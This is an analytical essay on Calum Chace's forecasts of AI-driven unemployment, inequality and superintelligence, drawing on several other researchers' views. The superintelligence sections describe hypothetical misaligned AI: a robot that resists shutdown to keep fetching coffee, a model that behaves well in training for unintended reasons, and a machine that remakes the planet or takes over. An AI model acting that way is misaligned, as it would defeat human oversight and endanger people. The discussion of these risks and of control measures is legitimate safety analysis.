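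Hanson is right that mass poverty need not shrink an economy, but he describes a possible end state, not the transition to it. Factories that make family cars cannot quickly switch to aircraft, and people who fear losing their jobs cut their spending in advance. In the same blog series as the Austrian story, Chace imagines workers selling their houses to raise cash while they still have jobs, which lowers house prices and pushes the largest economies towards a severe recession. *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes et al., 2024) likewise examines how job losses could set off a self-reinforcing recession that needs sustained government intervention. Contraction is a real danger during the transition, but Chace was wrong to call it inevitable.

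Hanson's point is a stronger objection to an argument that Chace made in 2025. Chace hoped that the owners of the machines would accept heavy taxes, because if they let everyone else starve they would have no customers and their machines would be useless. In the example, however, the ten owners already receive 97 per cent of all income. A supermarket chain needs millions of customers, but the owners as a group do not, because they can sell to one another or have their machines make what they want.

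The example is more encouraging about the cost of sharing. Bringing the other 90 people back up to 10 each would take 810, or 28 per cent of the owners' income. Each owner would still have 210, which is 21 times what they started with. Many governments already tax high incomes more heavily than that. The difficulty is political, since the owners could afford to share but would have no commercial need to. In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho add that inequality could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs survive, because a larger share of income may go to owners of capital. Governments may therefore face this problem well before most people are unemployable.

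### Would people miss their jobs?

Chace is least worried about meaning. In 2025 he cited a Gallup survey in which only 20 per cent of workers worldwide reported, in his words, "finding meaningful connection in their jobs". In the 2026 paper he put the share truly engaged by their work at about 15 per cent. He concluded that most people find meaning outside work, and offered aristocrats, well-off retired people and children as proof that nobody needs a job to find it.

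Gallup measures engagement, which is different from how much a job matters to the worker. It asks workers whether they agree with twelve statements, for example that they know what their employer expects, have the right equipment, have recently received praise and have a best friend at work. Only one is about whether the organisation's purpose makes the job feel important. A badly managed nurse could score low and still think nursing worthwhile. Someone bored by a warehouse job may still depend on it for company, routine and self-respect.

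Research on unemployment suggests that many people do. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009), by the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people, compared with 16 per cent of those in work. Studies that followed the same people over time indicated that losing a job was partly a cause of the distress, not just a result.

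Some of this harm, however, comes from lost income and shame, which might both ease if nobody had a job and everyone had enough money. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found evidence for this in *Changing Identity* (2014), a study of German survey data. When long-term unemployed people reached retirement, their satisfaction with life rose markedly. Their daily lives had hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to work. This supports Chace's comparison with the retired better than the Gallup figures do. But most retired people can look back on a working life, and nobody knows how a generation that never expected to work would feel.

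Chace expects some people to struggle, for instance with drink and drugs, and thinks that helping them could occupy many of the others. In a Future Bite that he presents as optimistic, the government pays extra to "job sacrificers", who give up their jobs to others and keep their homes with the bills paid. The policy would take advantage of the fact that some people need work more than others. But it would help only while there were still jobs to hand over. In the story, a gulf still opens between the jobless and those in work, some of whom earn enormous sums.

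### The gods and the useless

A generous income would not remove Chace's deepest fear, the split between the gods and the useless. He turned this fear into a story set in the early 2040s, in which the economy works well. Most people live comfortably on UBI, and because they choose what to buy, companies know what to produce. New technology spreads quickly because companies earn more by selling to billions of people than to a few rich ones.

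If technology improves so fast that each new product is obsolete before it reaches ordinary people, the rich get every improvement first, including those that make people stronger and more intelligent, and the gap keeps widening. The rich withdraw to protected enclaves and meet others only in virtual reality, where they can hide how different they have become. Some conclude that they will eventually have to dominate or eliminate the rest of humanity.

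Chace doubts that capitalism can last, because UBI would share out income but leave the machines in private hands. In his optimistic scenario, a group of technology billionaires, joined by most of the super-rich, transfer their assets to collective ownership. They record the ownership on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls, so that the state does not own the assets either. But a blockchain could not make anyone give up the machines, so the solution depends on the goodwill of the owners Chace fears.

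Chace is more hopeful about governments in the 2026 paper. It includes a story set in 2033, in which AI replaces most workers within months and governments quickly nationalise the leading companies or regulate them so tightly that ownership makes little difference. One owner fights back but has almost no supporters except people on the payroll. These governments act while the companies still depend on them and before the owners have had time to enhance themselves, whereas the owners in the story of the gods and the useless have had about a decade. Chace writes in the same paper that he cannot yet say whether voters can keep their power once the economy no longer needs them.

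## Superintelligence and how it relates to the loss of jobs

If humans lost control of the machines, owners and governments would lose control of the economy. The second part of Chace's 2018 book deals with this possibility. He had already answered its main questions in posts and interviews around the time of *Surviving AI* (2015), and he has since changed some of his answers.

### From AGI to superintelligence

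In *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the editor Sophie Roell from about 2015, Chace described two ways to build an AGI. Engineers could keep improving narrow AI, the kind that does one thing well, with more data and faster computers. Or they could copy the human brain by slicing one very thinly, mapping its neurons and rebuilding the network in a computer. Chace thought copying was harder than people had once supposed, because each of the brain's 85 billion neurons is a small computer. He cited an estimate that a brain performs 10^21 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 performed about 3.4 × 10^16, so at one doubling every 18 months the hardware alone would take about 22 years. The leading laboratories have since progressed by improving narrow AI rather than by copying a brain.

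Chace told Roell that AGI might be four to eight decades away. In *Superintelligence*, an undated post promoting the 2015 book, he also guessed that AGI would arrive in the second half of this century, and he thought the first AGI would become a superintelligence within weeks or months. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the standard reason for expecting such a jump. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could design still better ones.

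Chace has since moved his dates closer. In *The Economic Singularity and the Five As* (2025), he suggested 2040 for the end of most jobs and expected a gap of a few years between that and superintelligence.

### Danger without malice

In his 2023 post, Chace writes that a superintelligence could destroy people simply because its goals were inconvenient to us, even if it felt no hatred and was not conscious. It might form these goals itself or receive them from its makers by mistake. His example is King Midas, who asked a god to make everything he touched turn to gold. The god granted the wish, which killed Midas's family and made his food inedible.

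The example rests on the argument that humans need specific conditions to survive, including a particular mixture of gases and a narrow range of temperatures. A superintelligence able to remake the planet could pursue countless goals, and few of them would require it to leave those conditions alone. Chace therefore wrote in the earlier post that, other things being equal, bad outcomes are more likely than good ones. A safe goal is also hard to specify. He told Roell that a machine instructed to make all humans happy might put everyone in a small coffin, feed them through a tube and stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains forever.

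Switching the machine off may not work either. *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence*, an episode of the London Futurists podcast that Chace hosts with David Wood, discusses a badly configured coffee fetcher. In the usual version of this example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

The weak point in this argument is "other things being equal", because nobody will pick a superintelligence's goals at random. Developers train today's models on human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, which should make goals that suit people much more likely than random selection would. But a model can behave well in training for reasons its developers never intended, and they may not find out until it is powerful.

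### The four Cs

Chace's 2023 scheme has four outcomes: cease, control, catastrophe and consent. "Cease" means that everyone permanently stops developing advanced AI. Chace thinks the West and China, which do nearly all the advanced work, might manage this, but computing keeps getting cheaper, so eventually a rogue state, a mafia or an errant billionaire could build it alone. "Control" means permanently constraining machines much more intelligent than people. Chace also finds this implausible, and asks how an ant could control a human. In a "catastrophe", a superintelligence that dislikes, fears or is indifferent to people changes something they depend on, such as the oxygen in the air. Under "consent", the superintelligence decides that people are harmless and of some value, and perhaps helps them to flourish.

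Chace is gloomier about control here than he used to be. In the earlier post he called making AI friendly a hard problem that "we can and must solve", and the 2018 book has a chapter titled "Ensuring that Superintelligence is Friendly". Giving up on the first two Cs leaves humanity's fate to the machine, so it matters whether he gave up too soon.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes a halt is achievable. In an interview with the podcaster Jim Rutt, he discussed a treaty to ban the race to superintelligence and how it compares with banning uranium enrichment. Enrichment plants are large and hard to hide, and so are the data centres that train the best models. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky propose that an international authority monitor anyone who has more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.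 They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. The publication ban addresses Chace's point about falling costs, but it is harder to enforce than the chip monitoring because an algorithm can be sent by email. Rutt tentatively thinks the treaty is a mistake.

Chace also makes a halt look harder than it is by requiring it to last forever. A twenty-year halt would help a great deal if researchers used it to learn how to control the machines. He seems to have softened a little on this point. On the podcast, he and Wood discussed why a halt looked more credible than it had a few years before, and whether it might become a "Plan B".

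Humans may have more control over a superintelligence than ants have over humans, because developers choose how to train it and may be able to avoid giving it goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty, but does not act in the world. People could use it to check what other AIs are about to do. Chace and Wood discussed designs of this general kind and the objection that bad actors may add agency in the hope of better performance. If so, control would need some of the same policing as a halt.

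Soares and Yudkowsky think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that developers don't write a model's goals line by line. The goals develop during training, and may end up as far from what the developers wanted as the human taste for ice cream is from what evolution was selecting for. Chace rejects the view that catastrophe is almost inevitable, because we don't know what a superintelligence will want. This is a fair objection to near certainty, but it isn't a reason to consent to building a superintelligence, and his own argument about the narrow conditions people need favours Soares.

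Chace's best hope is that people will merge with the superintelligence, probably by uploading their minds into it. They would no longer be human, but they could live as long as they liked. London Futurists' *Catastrophe and consent* distinguishes merging to seek control from merging as a consequence of consent. Only merging for control could protect anyone, and uploading would have to work before superintelligence arrives. Yet when Chace spoke to Roell, he listed uploading among the problems a superintelligence might solve for us. In that case, merging would be possible only after a good outcome and could not help bring one about.

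### Would intelligence run away?

Good's argument has long had serious critics. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six reasons why machine intelligence may never undergo runaway growth. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, did expect machines to overtake people in 30 or 40 years. Chace's "Calum's Rule" is that forecasts should specify their timeframe, because disagreements that look profound sometimes turn out to be only about timing. Chace and Walsh roughly agreed on the timing but disagreed about what would happen next, since Walsh thought people might have to program much of the improvement painfully themselves.

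Two of Walsh's reasons are that intelligence may have a limit, possibly not far above the human level, and that some problems are so hard that even exponential gains in computing will not solve them. Both points are sound, but people face the same hard problems, and a machine could outclass us without solving all of them.

Walsh also argues that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence is not a special tipping point. He is right that the average human level has no particular importance. Good's argument depends on whether a machine can do AI research without people, and a machine might be able to do that while remaining worse than a child at other things.

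Walsh thought one of the strongest objections was that doing a task well is different from being able to get better at it. Systems that had learned to recognise speech by 2016 had not improved deep learning; human researchers had done that. Recent evidence has weakened this objection. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company Jack Clark co-founded, now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a speed-up in Anthropic's progress that began in late 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. That figure does not refer to the share of research done by AI, and METR had to rely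 on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability.

The dispute now centres on Walsh's remaining reason, diminishing returns. If a machine's first improvement adds half its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, it can improve forever without its intelligence doubling.

In a simple model, whether AI progress runs away depends on how much more research each improvement needs than the last. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling its ability doubles the research done each month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential. If each needs only one and a half times as much, they take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense,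 although shortages of chips or energy would slow progress before then. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. In the model, though, ideas get harder to find in all three cases, so the outcome depends on how much harder. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) adds that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign of acceleration, but he was writing in September, before METR's November report.

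The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, again in Smith's summary, that AI research resembles mathematics. A computer can check many of the answers in both fields, so an AI can practise thousands of times. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough, and that talk of self-improvement lets people avoid the technical details. His complaint about missing details is fair, but OpenAI's engineers did not know how to solve Navier–Stokes either, and they built a system that solved it.

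A better reason for doubt is that research may improve only the abilities that researchers can score. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A laboratory could automate all its research and still get systems that do very well on tests but are mediocre at running a school.

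### Which singularity comes first?

In 2015 Chace thought the economic singularity would probably come "well before" the technological one. He expected automation to take jobs within three decades, and AGI to arrive only after 2050. By 2025 he had narrowed the gap to a few years, and his only stated reason for expecting a gap was that there is more to life than jobs. Presumably he means that a machine could do everything people do for money and still fall short of superintelligence.

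Expecting mass job losses before superintelligence makes sense if narrow machines take over one occupation after another, as in Chace's 2016 account. It fits badly with the avalanche of job losses he now predicts, in which nearly everyone keeps working until machines can do the last human-only jobs. A machine that can do those jobs is close to being an AGI, and Chace used to think an AGI would become a superintelligence within months. The 2033 story in the discussion paper has the same problem. The machines that replace most workers there, which Chace calls "Human-level Agentic Labour", have an adult's common sense and can do any human task unsupervised. By 2034 they are continuously improving themselves. The paper does not discuss superintelligence, but on his earlier estimate it would arrive while employers were still laying people off.

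Superintelligence could also come before mass unemployment. Chace expects human inertia to delay mass unemployment. That inertia holds back automation in hospitals and law firms, but hardly at all in an AI laboratory, which gets the newest model first and needs no customers or robots to use it on its own research. AI could therefore reach superintelligence in a few laboratories while nurses and drivers still had jobs. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a view now common among people who work on AI safety. In this view, mass unemployment is not one of the steps between today's AI and a transformed world, because AI automates most AI research within a few years and this quickly produces superintelligence, which then transforms the world.

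Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls this path a "silent intelligence explosion". The research group contrasts it with a "turbocharged economy", in which AI first drives growth and makes many people redundant, as Chace expects, and the intelligence explosion comes later. Forethought doubts that the silent path is likely enough to justify planning only for it. It argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems weaker than AGI should already have large effects, and that firms can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough.

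So far, AI has advanced much faster in research than in ordinary workplaces. It has solved a problem that defeated the best mathematicians for generations, and Clark, whose company sells AI, told an International Monetary Fund audience in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. He meant a general speed-up of science, which is a much weaker claim than superintelligence. American unemployment was still low at the time. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but says that current models lack basic learning abilities and that it is "totally wrong" to think they can automate all white-collar work.

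The two halves of Patel's view are consistent. Chace's 2026 paper says that AIs cannot yet take people's jobs, mainly because they lack context. A mathematical proof needs very little context and a computer can check it, whereas a receptionist's job depends largely on context. AI research is between the two, because a computer can test the code but someone must judge which expensive experiment to run next. AIs' lack of context may therefore protect AI researchers' jobs less than it protects most others.

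Superintelligence now looks at least as likely to arrive before mass unemployment as after it, which is the order Chace expects. This depends on returns to research holding up. If they fall quickly, the laboratories will slow down, and ordinary firms will have time to catch up with what AI can already do. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) describes a third possibility, that AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves other fields largely unaffected. Neither singularity would then be close. Quiggin, an economist, finds this possibility a bit more plausible than an AI takeover of the economy, though he says no one can tell for sure.

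### If superintelligence comes first

Most of Chace's plans for sharing income rely on governments that can tax, regulate or nationalise the companies that own the machines. After a catastrophe there would be nobody to pay. Under consent, people would receive what the superintelligence chose to give them, regardless of the tax rate. The plans work as written only if humans keep control, and then much depends on which humans have it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, Soares's colleague, said that anyone who could steer a superintelligence would be enormously powerful. A government might be unable to tax a company with that power.

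People would also get less warning if superintelligence came before the job losses, because most voters would still have jobs when the most important decisions were being made, and might see no emergency. Chace takes comfort from how quickly governments acted during Covid, but Covid was visibly filling hospitals. In his 2033 story, governments likewise make emergency plans because everyone can see that jobs are about to disappear.

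Forethought suggests that, on the silent path, people should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to slow development together, and could leave many other problems until superintelligent AI can help. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people cannot always delegate such challenges to later AI, and its examples include AI-enabled autocracies. Income is also a problem that people cannot leave entirely to later AI. A superintelligence could surely design a better benefits system than any ministry, but that system would be little use to people who no longer had the power to make anyone pay for it. They would need an enforceable claim on the machines' output before they lost that power.

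Forethought adds that it may be possible to influence the order, for instance if funders speed up AI that helps people coordinate. Chace's order would not necessarily be safer. Very rapid economic growth might leave society richer and more alert to AI, or it might produce a growing unemployed class while small elites make the key decisions in private. Governments can prepare for either order by choosing the right trigger for redistribution. A scheme that starts when unemployment passes 20 per cent would start too late if superintelligence came first. One that starts when AI companies' profits pass a set share of national income might start in time, but a laboratory that kept its best model for its own research could reach superintelligence before it made much profit. Governments would therefore also need to know how much of the laboratories' research AI is doing.
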